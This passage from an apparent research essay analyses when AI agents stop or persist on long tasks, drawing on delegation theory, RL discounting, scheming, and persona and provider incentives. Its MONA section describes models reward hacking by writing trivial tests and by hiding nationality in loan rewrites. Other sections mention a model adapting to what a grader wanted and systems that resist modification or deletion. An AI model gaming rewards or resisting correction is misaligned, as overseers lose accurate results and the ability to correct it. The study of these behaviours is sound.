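A better test would start from an outcome that already affects what the model does, because delay can't weaken an incentive that has no effect. The bitcoin task that Betley and colleagues used is promising. Researchers could tell the model in some runs that the recipient would get the money today and in others that the recipient would get it in a year, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the model retries the payment.

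Researchers measuring a model's discount rate would also have to hold the chance of payment fixed, because risk can look like impatience. If a promised payment has a 5% chance of falling through each month, a perfectly patient agent will treat it much as an agent with a monthly discount rate of 0.05 treats a guaranteed payment. A model may assume such a risk even if the prompt doesn't mention it, since delayed payments in real life sometimes fail to arrive.

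The researchers could test stationarity by moving both dates back by the same amount and checking whether the choice changes. To test for the reversals that Strotz described, they would also have to let the time pass. Early in a long task, the agent could commit to a stopping date, then face the decision again on that date with the evidence it had expected. A changed decision would be hard to interpret if the agent's notes had grown in the meantime, so a second copy of the agent should face the decision with the same notes but no earlier plan.

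Researchers could then use the six-month end date to test whether the future affects the stopping decision itself. They would run the same project with several end dates and several values for a success, and check whether one pair of r and η predicts all the stopping times. With enough combinations, the test could show that no pair does, which is an advantage over fitting a discount rate to a single set of choices.

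The test would also have to establish whether the agent discounts by calendar time or by step. In Guo's model r applies to calendar time, but a language-model agent acts in steps. Ordering a lab test and waiting a week for the result might take one step, while reading papers for an afternoon might take 200. An agent that discounted by the step would discount a payoff much more over the afternoon than over the week. Researchers could separate the two by varying the stated dates while keeping the number of steps the same, and then varying the number of steps while keeping the dates the same. If only the steps mattered, the agent would have no fixed discount rate per month, and the company could make it look more patient by letting it do several things in one step.

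## What training in episodes does to an agent's horizon

If a language model did discount by the step, training would be an obvious cause, because the training algorithm has its own discount factor.

### The discount factor in training

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to maximize its expected total reward in an episode:

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … + γ^T R_T]

R₀ is the reward after the first step, R_T is the reward after the last, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. A reward k steps away counts γ^k times as much as an immediate one. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%. The weights γ^k over an endless series of steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which researchers call the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99, although later rewards still count.

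We can't convert γ into a monthly discount rate without knowing how long a step takes. If each step takes five minutes, a γ of 0.99 corresponds to a rate of about 88 a month, so a payoff loses 94% of its value in a day. If each step takes a week, the same γ corresponds to a rate of 0.04 a month. Discounting per token would be much steeper, because a model may write 10,000 tokens in one attempt. Even with a γ of 0.999 per token, the final reward would be worth less than 0.01% of its full value when the model writes the first token.

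Developers who score only the final outcome can avoid this by not discounting. Pu and colleagues describe a method for coding agents in which every step of an attempt shares a single score. The first command in a fifty-turn attempt gets as much credit as the last, which amounts to a γ of 1. This isn't universal, since the survey of agentic reinforcement learning mentioned earlier keeps a discount factor in its general formula.

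When the discount factor γ is 1, a consequence counts in full until the episode ends and not at all afterward. Neither an exponential nor a hyperbolic discounter treats the future this way. So this kind of training has a horizon but no discount rate, and we can't infer Guo's r from the training settings even if the model learned to weigh consequences exactly this way.

### Paying 1 now to gain 3 later

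Suppose the battery company's agent can write careful notes at the end of a session. Doing so lowers its reward by 1 point in the current episode and raises it by 3 points in the next. Whether training reinforces note-writing depends on which rewards the algorithm credits to that action.

In the coding episodes described earlier, the software discards the environment after each attempt. The agent's notes never reach the next attempt, so only the effort of writing them affects training.

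Even if the notes survive, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm discourages writing them. It makes an action more or less likely according to the reward of the episode that contains it, so it credits the extra 3 points to whatever the agent does in the next episode. An agent that often writes notes also often inherits them, but it gets the inherited 3 points whether or not it writes new ones. On average, those points therefore favor neither choice, and training makes writing less likely because it lowers the current episode's reward by 1 point.

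Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers an agent that can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Developers might call each day an episode, but that label doesn't determine what training rewards. Carlsmith therefore distinguishes the "intuitive episode", the unit the developers have chosen, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training directly pushes the model to care about consequences.

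An agent's horizon can differ from the one set in training even when developers try to prevent it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, built a test in which cooperating loses half a point now and gains one point at the next step. They set the discount factor γ to 0, so that only the immediate reward should matter, and simple learners almost never cooperated. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, although neither the rewards nor γ had changed. Learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the delayed points, so they scored well and the procedure copied them.

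Another algorithm, Q-learning, produced cooperation in three of five runs without using a population. It estimates the average reward that comes with each action. Suppose the battery agent writes notes in 95% of episodes during one phase and in 5% during another phase of equal length. Episodes in which it writes notes then average 1.7 points, and the others average 0.3, because the agent has usually inherited notes when it writes them. The average is higher for writing notes even though writing them always lowers that episode's reward.

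The table shows how several setups would treat the notes.

| Training setup | What counts toward writing notes | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The environment resets after each episode | −1 | Discourages it |
| Notes survive, but each action gets credit only for its own episode | −1 | Discourages it |
| One total covers both episodes, with 100 steps between cost and gain and a γ of 0.99 | −1 + 0.37 × 3 = +0.1 | Slightly reinforces it |
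| The same total with a γ of 0.98 | −1 + 0.13 × 3 = −0.6 | Discourages it |
| Developers copy the long-lived agents with the best recent scores | About +2 per episode | Reinforces it |
| An overseer predicts the later gain and rewards it immediately | −1 + 3 = +2 | Reinforces it |

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that each one inherits another's investments. It brought cooperation down to nearly the level of the simple learners in most of these tests, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender.

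Companies that develop language models also select among finished versions. If a developer kept whichever version did best on month-long customer projects, this selection would favor note-writing much as population-based training does. The effect would probably be much weaker, because a developer compares only a few versions.

### Three agents that fit the same training

We can't infer what a trained model cares about from the incentivized episode alone. In Carlsmith's example, a model rewarded for collecting gold coins within ten minutes could learn to want coins within those ten minutes, or to want as many coins as possible over all time. Both aims might earn the same reward, so training could produce either.

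Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. They assume that a pattern gains influence when the behavior it produces leads training to strengthen it. Training can strengthen very different patterns equally.

Suppose a developer trains the battery agent on simulated projects that reset after each attempt. Training might produce an agent that wants the current project to pass its final test. It might instead produce an agent with an aim beyond the episode, such as better batteries in the world or more influence for itself, that passes the test because doing so serves that aim. Or the agent might have no such aim and just follow patterns such as "if a candidate fails, order the next one" and "if the report is complete, submit it". Mallen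 and Shlegeris would call the agent that seeks influence for a later purpose a schemer, and they call a working mixture of narrower motivations and patterns a kludge.

All three agents can submit identical work, because no training episode offers a choice between success now and success later. More episodes of the same kind wouldn't separate them. The difference could still reverse the bias that Guo's model is about. Take the agent from the earlier examples, with an η of 2 and a discount rate of 0.1 a month, and suppose that it cares only about results in the current session. A success is worth less to it near the end, when little time remains to benefit. With x months left, it gives up when its probability that the additives are good falls below

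1 / (1 + η + λη(1 − e^(−rx))/r)

This threshold is 4.3% if the session never ends, 8.3% with six months left, 20% with one month left and 33% at the end. If each session lasts a week, an agent that starts at 50% will test for at most 0.9 months without a success, while the company wants 1.70 months. The agent stops too early even though it values success much more than the company does.

To tell the three agents apart, researchers would have to offer choices that training didn't include.

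| Choice or change | Wants success in this session | Wants outcomes beyond it | Has patterns with no horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notes cost 1 point now and add 3 later | Doesn't write them | Writes them | Writes them if the situation triggers a learned pattern |
| The later gain falls to 0.5 points | Still doesn't write them | Stops writing them | Does what it did before |
| The session is about to end | Needs a higher probability to continue | Changes little | Changes only if it learned a response to that cue |

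Until someone runs such a test, the case for each agent rests on the influences on training other than reward, which Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors. A single broad aim may take fewer parameters to represent than many separate patterns, and it can guide a model in an unfamiliar environment where none of its patterns apply. But patterns are quicker because they don't require reasoning about distant consequences, and if a developer uses only a few reward functions, a model may need only one narrow motivation for each. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that pre-training still strongly shapes how current models behave after reinforcement learning, partly because many models never try the behavior that would earn the most reward.

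Anders (2026), in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?*, suggests that pre-training might give models longer horizons. Ordinary text refers to an AI model by one name, as if all its copies were a single individual, so a model could start out pursuing reward for every copy that shares its weights. Reinforcement learning might not remove this tendency, because if one episode can't affect another, a model that cares about other episodes doesn't reduce the reward it gets in its own.

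The best evidence that training can produce an agent interested in reward is the o3 experiment described earlier, in which a late checkpoint changed its behavior to suit what it believed the grader wanted. But an agent would have done this whether it wanted reward only in the current episode or in all episodes. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the original model leaves out reflection. An agent that thinks about its own aims might change them in ways its training rewards don't predict.

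### Shortening the horizon on purpose

Myopic training gives an action no credit for what happens after a set point. With a γ of 0, for example, each action gets credit only for its own immediate reward. An agent trained this way would have little reason to learn useful preparation, such as reading the literature before ordering a test. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to solve this problem. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step an overseer, which can be a person or another model, predicts how much the action will help later. Training then maximizes

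immediate reward + the overseer's approval

for that step alone. The approval has to come from a forecast and can't depend on what the action actually leads to.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent combines several steps to get a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct test cases even if they were too easy. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests, which it could pass without solving the problem. Under MONA the rewards were the same, but success in the coding step no longer counted toward the test-writing step. The model earned less reward in training than under ordinary reinforcement learning, but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The starting point was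 artificial, because the researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described the finances of a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, more favorably than the identical finances of an English one. When the researchers switched the applicants' nationalities and kept everything else the same, this model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score barely changed.

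Both of those tasks had only two steps. The researchers tested longer sequences in a simple grid game, where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera first. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, analyzed the data the researchers released for one version of this game. Agents with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time. MONA agents never cheated and did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time.

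When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the horizon in the grid game, cheating became more common. But when they added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. In the loan task, they also tried calculating approval by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result. The hidden nationality returned, because the model learned to influence the copy.

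A realistic overseer would also make mistakes. Heath replaced the perfect forecasts with ones from a small trained classifier. The best agent still didn't cheat, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the result doesn't show that imperfect approval is safe.

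MONA's main drawback is that an agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. For current systems, they recommend better monitoring rather than MONA, which they see as preparation for much more capable systems.

In the battery project, MONA would include in the agent's reward the approval of an overseer who values future results. With the company's η of 0.5, an agent that counted only the current month's results would test the additives only at a probability of at least 67%, so it wouldn't start at 50%. At the company's threshold for stopping, testing brings in only 23% of what the safe task would, so the overseer's approval would have to make up the other 77%. If the overseer shared the company's values and discount rate,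 the approval would be exactly that large, and the agent could stop when the company wanted without caring about the future.

Myopic training doesn't guarantee a myopic agent, however. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, it may pursue long-term strategies that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA removes one source of a long horizon, but it doesn't remove any long horizon the model acquired in pre-training.

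### When an agent's memory lasts

Deployed agents increasingly keep notes, accounts and records from one session to the next. Su argues that this continuity can work like a discount factor. In Su's theorem, the agent chooses between high and low effort in each period. High effort costs c_H and succeeds with probability p_H, while low effort costs c_L and succeeds with probability p_L. The principal pays a bonus w for each success it can verify, which it manages to do with probability q. The agent's average payoff per period is therefore

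u_H = wqp_H − c_H or u_L = wqp_L − c_L

After a verified failure, the principal stops paying bonuses forever. Su's δ is the weight that the agent gives to the next period's payoff. If steady effort brings u_H in every period and slacking brings u_L once and nothing afterward, the agent works hard when

δ ≥ (u_L − u_H) / u_L

Suppose the bonus is 10, the principal verifies 80% of results, high effort costs 3 and succeeds 70% of the time, and low effort costs 1 and succeeds 50% of the time. Then u_H is 2.6, u_L is 3, and a δ of only 0.13 is enough.

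This number is too low, because the proof in Su's paper assumes that low effort is always caught and high effort never fails. In the example, the chance of a verified failure in each period is 24% with high effort and 40% with low effort. High effort therefore raises the agent's chance of keeping the relationship by only 16 percentage points, and the δ the agent needs rises to 0.56. If high effort costs 4 instead of 3, Su's formula gives 0.47, but with the example's failure rates no δ below 1 is enough.

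The larger difficulty is that the discount factor δ combines the chance that the agent will still be there next period with how much the agent values what happens then. Su says δ belongs to the software that runs the agent and not to the model's weights, so a company could raise it by preserving the agent's memory and record. Memory can raise the chance that the agent will still be there, but δ stays at zero if the agent places no value on later periods.

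An agent that cares about later outcomes may still not care about its own survival. If it wants better batteries, it loses nothing when the company replaces it with an equally good agent. If it wants reward for every copy that shares its weights, as Anders suggests some models might, erasing one copy's memory takes away little of what it wants. An agent that wants only success in the current episode is harder to predict, because it might treat a months-long project with continuous memory as a single episode.

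Su's evidence that continuity affects effort comes from a simulation whose agent has a term for future payoffs built into its decision rule, so the simulation can't test whether real models have such a term. Removing the term lowered the return on computing costs by only 0.1%, because the simulated bonuses were already large enough to make effort worthwhile. The theorem implies that continuity should matter most when verification is weak, but continuity raised effort by about 2% with weak verification and 5% with stronger verification. Su calls this "a boundary case" rather than support for the theorem, and says the most important next experiment is a test with weak verification and small bonuses.

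In the simulation, effort also fades quickly without a lasting relationship, halving every 41.5 tasks under a fixed prompt. This result reproduces Su's setting for that condition, a decay constant of 60 tasks, which produces a half-life of 41.6.

Su's experiment with real models didn't test continuity either, because continued employment appeared only as a phrase in some of the prompts. A proper test would make the agent's memory actually depend on its verified results and compare its effort with that of an agent that keeps its memory regardless. Researchers would also need to make the memory useless to the user, because otherwise an agent might protect it to do a better job later, without valuing its own continuation.

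Lasting memory can lengthen an agent's effective horizon in another way. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that when many copies of a model read and write the same memory, the notes undergo selection. Suppose the battery company's agents share such a memory. A note that recommends more testing leads to more sessions, in which agents may read it and copy it into new notes, while fewer agents read a note that recommends stopping, because it ends the project. The memory could gradually fill with reasons to continue, even if no copy of the model cared about anything beyond its current session.

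Developers might also keep training an agent on the results of its deployed work. A reader commenting on Mallen and Shlegeris's post asked how their model would apply in that case, since selection would no longer stop at deployment. If the updates credited the agent's early decisions with results from months later, the incentivized episode would grow to months. Developers would then have to measure the agent's horizon again after each update.

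## Whose payoffs they would be: the model, the persona or the provider

An update during a project also makes it unclear whether the battery company still has the same agent. In Guo's model, the agent who judges the additives at the start also tests them, gives up safe income to do so, and gains from any success months later. If different parties filled these roles, a reward promised for the sixth month would give the party deciding in the first month no reason to act differently. Delegation theory therefore needs one party that makes the decisions, receives the payoffs and lasts as long as the relationship.

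A human employee's payoffs belong to the employee, but a language model agent's could belong to at least four things: the session, the persona set by the prompt, the model or the provider. Over six months, the battery company might start hundreds of sessions, rewrite the agent's prompt twice and switch to a newer model, all while paying the same provider.

| Candidate | What persists | What it could gain or lose | Who can change it |
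| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The trained weights | A file of numbers, until the developer replaces or deletes it | Its survival in its current form | The developer |
| A running instance | One conversation and its notes | The continuation of the conversation and success at its current task | Whoever runs it, by editing, copying, rewinding or ending it |
| The persona | A character that training and prompts can recreate in many conversations, and even in later models | Whatever the character cares about | The developer through training, the customer through the prompt, and users through what they write |
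| The provider | A company with accounts, contracts and a reputation | Revenue, computing costs and future business | Its owners and managers, and customers through what they agree to pay for |

### Weights and running instances

The weights behind the battery company's agent may also run its competitors' agents, and it is hard to see how a breakthrough for one customer would benefit the weights. They could lose something if the developer retired them, but only if the system identified with its weights. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems conceive of themselves, points out that such a system might resist modification or deletion. One that identified with its persona might instead try to get its transcripts into the next model's training data. A threat to retire the model would matter much more to the first system than to the second. According to the paper, telling a model which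 of these identities to adopt can change its behavior as much as giving it different goals.

Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to something closer to the running instance, a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation rather than an abstract model or a particular machine. A forum post, *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors*, compares this entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart even though it runs on many computers. That is enough continuity for one long session, but a six-month project would have many sessions linked only by notes, and a promise made in one session might not bind the next.

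The company can also copy and rewind an instance, which it can't do with an employee. *The Artificial Self* describes how a person bargaining with a chatbot can return to an earlier point and try again, remembering the first attempt when the chatbot does not.

This undermines one of Guo's results. In the earlier example, an agent that started at 20% revealed this only by stopping after 1.70 months, when the company could no longer use the information. With a language model, the company could tell a copy that tests had failed month after month, and learn within an hour when the copy would give up. It could then allow the original only the 0.32 months that the company prefers.

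A copy that foresaw this would pretend to be more optimistic if it cared about the original's project, but would have no reason to if it cared only about its own conversation. Identical copies can have identical preferences without sharing a payoff, just as two people can each want the last ticket. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) similarly argues that two systems can have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern.

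### The persona as a character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model as a simulator that can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone. In this account, the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, and only the characters it plays can appear to have them.

They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions. A chatbot told to think of an object doesn't settle on one. It only gives answers that fit its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, it may name a different object that fits just as well. A model's private estimate of the additives could be equally unsettled, whereas Guo's agent knows θ from the start. To check, the company could ask for the estimate many times from the same point in the conversation. If the answers varied widely, the agent probably had no definite estimate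 to hide. The company could give it one by having it write down a number before the project began.

Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and warned that further training might blur the line between simulator and character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to trained assistants. They say that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, as we do to a character in a novel, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the network that produces it.

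Some of the evidence comes from models trained to write insecure code. If the training prompts don't ask for insecure code, the model may go on to express a desire to harm people in unrelated conversations. This doesn't happen if the prompts do ask for it, although the code is the same. The model seems to learn what kind of character would write such code in that situation. By the same logic, rewarding an agent for never abandoning a task might teach it to play a stubborn character.

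Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. On one view, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant for its own reasons, like an actor who makes Hamlet argue for higher pay for actors. On the opposite view, the network is like an operating system, and any goals belong to the characters it runs. On an intermediate view, training produces a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. A model trained to keep users engaged might switch characters until one held the user's attention, even if no character had that aim. A continuation bias could arise the same way, if the model switched to an optimistic researcher whenever a cautious one would have quit, and asking either character about its values wouldn't reveal the bias.

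One of their experiments suggests that training gives a model preferences that persist outside the Assistant role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads meant a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, so it wasn't speaking as the Assistant. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The same tendency appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model usually chose heads and tails about equally often.

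Marks and colleagues think the network itself may have absorbed the preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the network writes. Other evidence counts against the network having strong aims of its own. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual dialogue format, it treated the request as a line in a data file and completed the file, much as a base model would. They expect longer post-training to create more opportunities for the network to develop aims that belong to no character. But they did not find that the persona became a worse guide to behavior in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

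The battery company would rather the model had stable preferences that don't depend on its persona, even inconvenient ones, because the company could measure them once and rely on them. If the payoffs belong to the persona, anything that changes the persona can change them.

### Giving a character something to lose

A prompt can also specify payoffs for the role. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) did this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, a study of escalation of commitment, which is the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what one has already put in. They ran 6,500 trials, all with OpenAI's o4-mini.

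In the first experiment, the model played a financial executive who chose one of two divisions to receive $10 million for research. Five years later, it had another $20 million to divide between them. If its chosen division had done badly, the model gave that division only $4.65 million on average, slightly less than the $5.18 million it gave when a predecessor had made the failed choice. People in the original version of this experiment invested most after their own choices had failed. The model cut the failed division's funding even though, according to the prompt, its job depended on sound judgment.

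In the last experiment, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for over twenty years. The executive held stock options tied to the division, feared for his job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. This time the model gave the division an average of 68.95% of $50 million, and at least 60% in nearly every trial.

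The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the executive's identity caused the change. Barkett and colleagues didn't run the second scenario without the personal details, and compared the result with an even split instead. The stock options also make the behavior hard to interpret. If funding the division raises the value of the options, the executive may be pursuing his own payoff, which would be a strategic bias. Or the model may just be writing what a proud executive would do in such a story. To tell these apart, researchers could keep the biography but tie the options to the growing division. If the model then shifted funding to that division, the payoffs in the role would be working as incentives.

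Barkett and colleagues also had two copies of the model discuss the investment. The copies kept funding the failing division in 99.2% of trials when they were equals, and in 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. These results need replication, because the reported figures conflict. The average share for one division was 46% in one group and 99% in the other. The overall average should therefore be about 73%, but the paper gives 49%.

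Guo's company has to take its agent's ηₐ as given, but a company that writes its agent's prompt may help set it. For example, a prompt that describes the agent as a scientist who has defended these additives for ten years could create a bias that a plainer prompt would avoid.

### Training a character to give up

Training a persona can also affect when a model stops, even if the training data contain nothing about stopping. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions that expressed one belief about the self, such as "I am incapable" or "I am capable".

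The researchers then told versions of three small models that their answers to math problems were wrong. The "incapable" versions were 9 to 14 percentage points more likely than the "capable" ones to stop instead of trying again. They also chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often on factual questions that both versions could answer. In two of the three models, training on reactions that expressed worthlessness rather than worth increased stopping almost as much, so a generally gloomy character may be enough to make a model stop more often.

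Wu and colleagues trained the models in one role, that of an ordinary person talking with a counselor. When they switched to a standard assistant prompt or removed the prompt, the trained belief still influenced the models' answers to a questionnaire, at 44% to 88% of its original strength. This supports the view that training leaves dispositions that outlast a role. But in three of four models, a single sentence in the prompt stating the belief, without any training, increased stopping about as much as training did.

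This experiment didn't change what a success was worth. It may have made the models expect less success from their own work, which also shortens the work in Guo's model. For example, the agent that stops after 3.09 months would stop after 2.20 if it expected good additives to yield a success every two months, instead of every month, when it does the testing. It would still value each success the same. A company that assumed the usual success rate would estimate the agent's η at 0.82 instead of 2, mistaking lower expectations for a difference in payoffs.

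We can't tell how much a persona would change the length of a real project, because Wu and colleagues measured the probability of prewritten replies and did not have the models work on long tasks. They also compared the two trained versions only with each other, so a "capable" persona may not persist any longer than an untrained model.

### Paying the provider

The provider fits standard theory best. It earns revenue, pays for computing and expects to be in business next year. It can sign an enforceable contract and receive a bonus. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen model an AI agent as maximizing the customer's payment minus the cost of the work. They acknowledge that they partly conflate agents with their providers, but argue that agents could acquire their providers' priorities by design or through training.

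A provider's pricing can also indicate the direction of its bias. A provider that profits on each token it sells earns more the longer the agent works, so it is biased toward continuing, like Guo's agent. If it charges a flat subscription instead, every extra step costs it money, which gives it a reason to stop the agent early or use a cheaper model.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen cite a decline in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and to setting the default effort level to medium. Both changes saved computation. This is evidence about how a provider behaves, since people at the company chose the settings. The model could have worked less under those settings even if it had no interest in saving money.

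Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, make the paying party explicit. Their agent is a contractor that chooses a language model, pays for its tokens and receives a share, α, of the value of the result. Leaving aside the tokens a model uses before it can answer at all, they assume that spending x tokens gives an accuracy of M(1 − e^(−kx)). M is the highest accuracy the model can reach, and k is how quickly it approaches it. If each token costs c, the contractor earns most by spending

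x = (1/k) ln(αMk/c)

A larger share therefore pays for more tokens, and a large enough share makes it worthwhile to switch to a better model. Sreenivas and Larson fitted these curves to real models. In one test, the contractor could solve math problems with a small Llama model or a larger one that cost four times as much per token. The theory predicts that the contractor will switch to the larger model when its share reaches 37%. On the fitted curves, accuracy then jumps from about 47% to 70%, so the customer does best by offering just enough to trigger the switch. A simple learning algorithm playing the contractor switched at 41%.

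The algorithm responded to incentives because the researchers defined its reward as payment minus cost. The language models it chose between were tools that had no payoffs and made no decisions of their own. When Sreenivas and Larson had a stronger language model play the contractor instead, it generally chose the right model but not the right number of tokens.

A contract can thus influence which model the provider uses and how much computing it pays for. But the provider receives the payment, while the running model has read the research and decides when to stop, so the provider has its own delegation problem in getting the model to make good decisions. It can retrain the model, but this affects all its customers, so a contract with one battery company gives it little reason to do so.

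Checking the work is also harder than in these experiments. Sreenivas and Larson assume it costs nothing, which is reasonable for math problems with known answers. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe a contract for cases where checking is expensive. The contract inspects only short answers and pays for those a stronger model judges to be good. It left the customer 14% better off than the best simpler contract. But if the battery agent gives up, the only way to find out whether the additives would have worked is to do more of the testing. Paying only for breakthroughs doesn't solve this either. If the battery company still pays for the lab, the provider gains from a success and loses little from a wasted month, so it has a reason to let a hopeless project continue.

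Researchers could test whether the model itself has taken on its provider's interests by keeping the weights and settings the same and changing only the pricing described in the prompt. If the model worked longer when told that the customer paid by the token, it might have taken on the provider's interest in revenue. But any mention of payment might make a model work longer, so researchers would also have to tell some copies that the extra revenue went to someone other than the provider.

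## Whether agents keep going from preference or from habit

An agent could work too long even if pricing had no effect on how long it worked. Guo's agent has a strategic bias to do so, because it values a success more than the principal does. A language model might instead misjudge its chances, follow an instruction to keep trying, or continue out of a habit learned in training. The battery company would see the agent stop late in every case, but each cause needs a different remedy.

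### How researchers test for a habit

Psychologists identify a habit by checking whether the behavior continues after its outcome loses value. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then taught some rats to dislike the food they had pressed for and others to dislike the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever but gave them no food. The test has to leave out the food because a rat that received it could learn on the spot that pressing now produces something it dislikes.

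Rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than rats that disliked the free food. The pressing was therefore goal-directed, because it depended on how much the rats currently valued the food. If both groups had pressed equally often, the pressing would have been a habit.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) explain how an animal could show either pattern. It could store one number for each action, summarizing the reward that has tended to follow. Or it could plan by working out what each action will lead to and what that outcome is worth now. Suppose the battery company's agent has stored a value of 0.8 for "order another test". If the company loses interest in the additives, the value stays at 0.8 until new experience lowers it. An agent that plans would conclude at once that another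 test can't lead to anything worthwhile.

In the rat experiments that Daw and colleagues review, moderately trained rats pressed a lever less after the food lost its value, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. But when the rats had two actions that led to two different foods, even extensively trained rats responded to the loss of value. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on planning or habit depending on which is more certain in the circumstances. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each additional step adds error. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* adds that in many studies, actions did not become habits even after extensive training. So we can't conclude that a language model acts from habit just because its developer trained it heavily.

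A language model doesn't fit either description neatly. Tendencies strengthened by reinforcement learning could persist after a change in what success is worth, as stored values do. But the model can also plan by writing out the consequences of an action before taking it. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports that a Qwen model internally tracks whether its current approach is going well, and that this signal affects how often the model backtracks on math problems. If the signal stayed high during a hopeless project, even an agent with no habit of continuing would continue, because it would mistakenly believe the project was going well.

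### Four reasons for the same late stop

The agent in the running example, with an η of 2, stops after 3.09 months. An agent with the company's own η of 0.5 would stop at exactly the same time if it wrongly started at 80% instead of 50%. So would an agent ordered to work for 3.09 months, or one with a habit of that length. The company has to change something to tell these agents apart.

| Why the agent continues | A success loses value | The agent gets better evidence about its chances | The company says that stopping is acceptable |
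| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic bias | Stops sooner | Adjusts, but still continues longer than the company would | Changes little, unless the agent values the company's approval |
| Mistaken belief | Stops sooner | Stops when the company would, once the evidence corrects the belief | Changes little, unless the message is itself evidence |
| Obedience | No change, unless the instructions mention value | No change, unless the instructions mention evidence | Stops sooner |
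| Habit | No change | Changes only if training linked that evidence to stopping | Changes only if training linked such messages to stopping |

If the value of a success halved, the agent with the strategic bias would stop after 1.70 months and the overoptimistic one wouldn't start. The other two would still stop after 3.09 months. If the company instead proved that the starting probability was 50%, the overoptimistic agent would stop after 1.70 months, while the biased agent, which already believed this, wouldn't change.

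The last row makes a habit hard to recognize in a language model. A trained tendency can depend on the prompt, so a model may persist under one set of instructions and stop under another without weighing the outcome. Flexible behavior therefore doesn't rule out a habit. Researchers can rule one out only by changing what the outcome is worth while keeping the instructions the same.

### How training could teach persistence

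Suppose a coding agent is stuck and has probability p of fixing the bug in its remaining steps. Under the pass-or-fail reward described earlier, which ignores the number of steps, stopping now earns 0 and continuing earns p on average, so continuing is never worse, however small p is.

Two changes to the reward would make stopping worthwhile. The developer could charge c for each step, and could give credit b for stopping with an accurate report of the problem. If the agent has n steps left and would use them all, continuing pays only when

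p > b + cn

With 50 steps left, a penalty of 0.002 per step and no credit for stopping, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 10%. If stopping with a good report earns 0.2, the threshold rises to 30%.

Adding impossible tasks to training wouldn't be enough without such a change. The algorithm learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all earn 0, even if one stopped after 10 steps and another used all 80.

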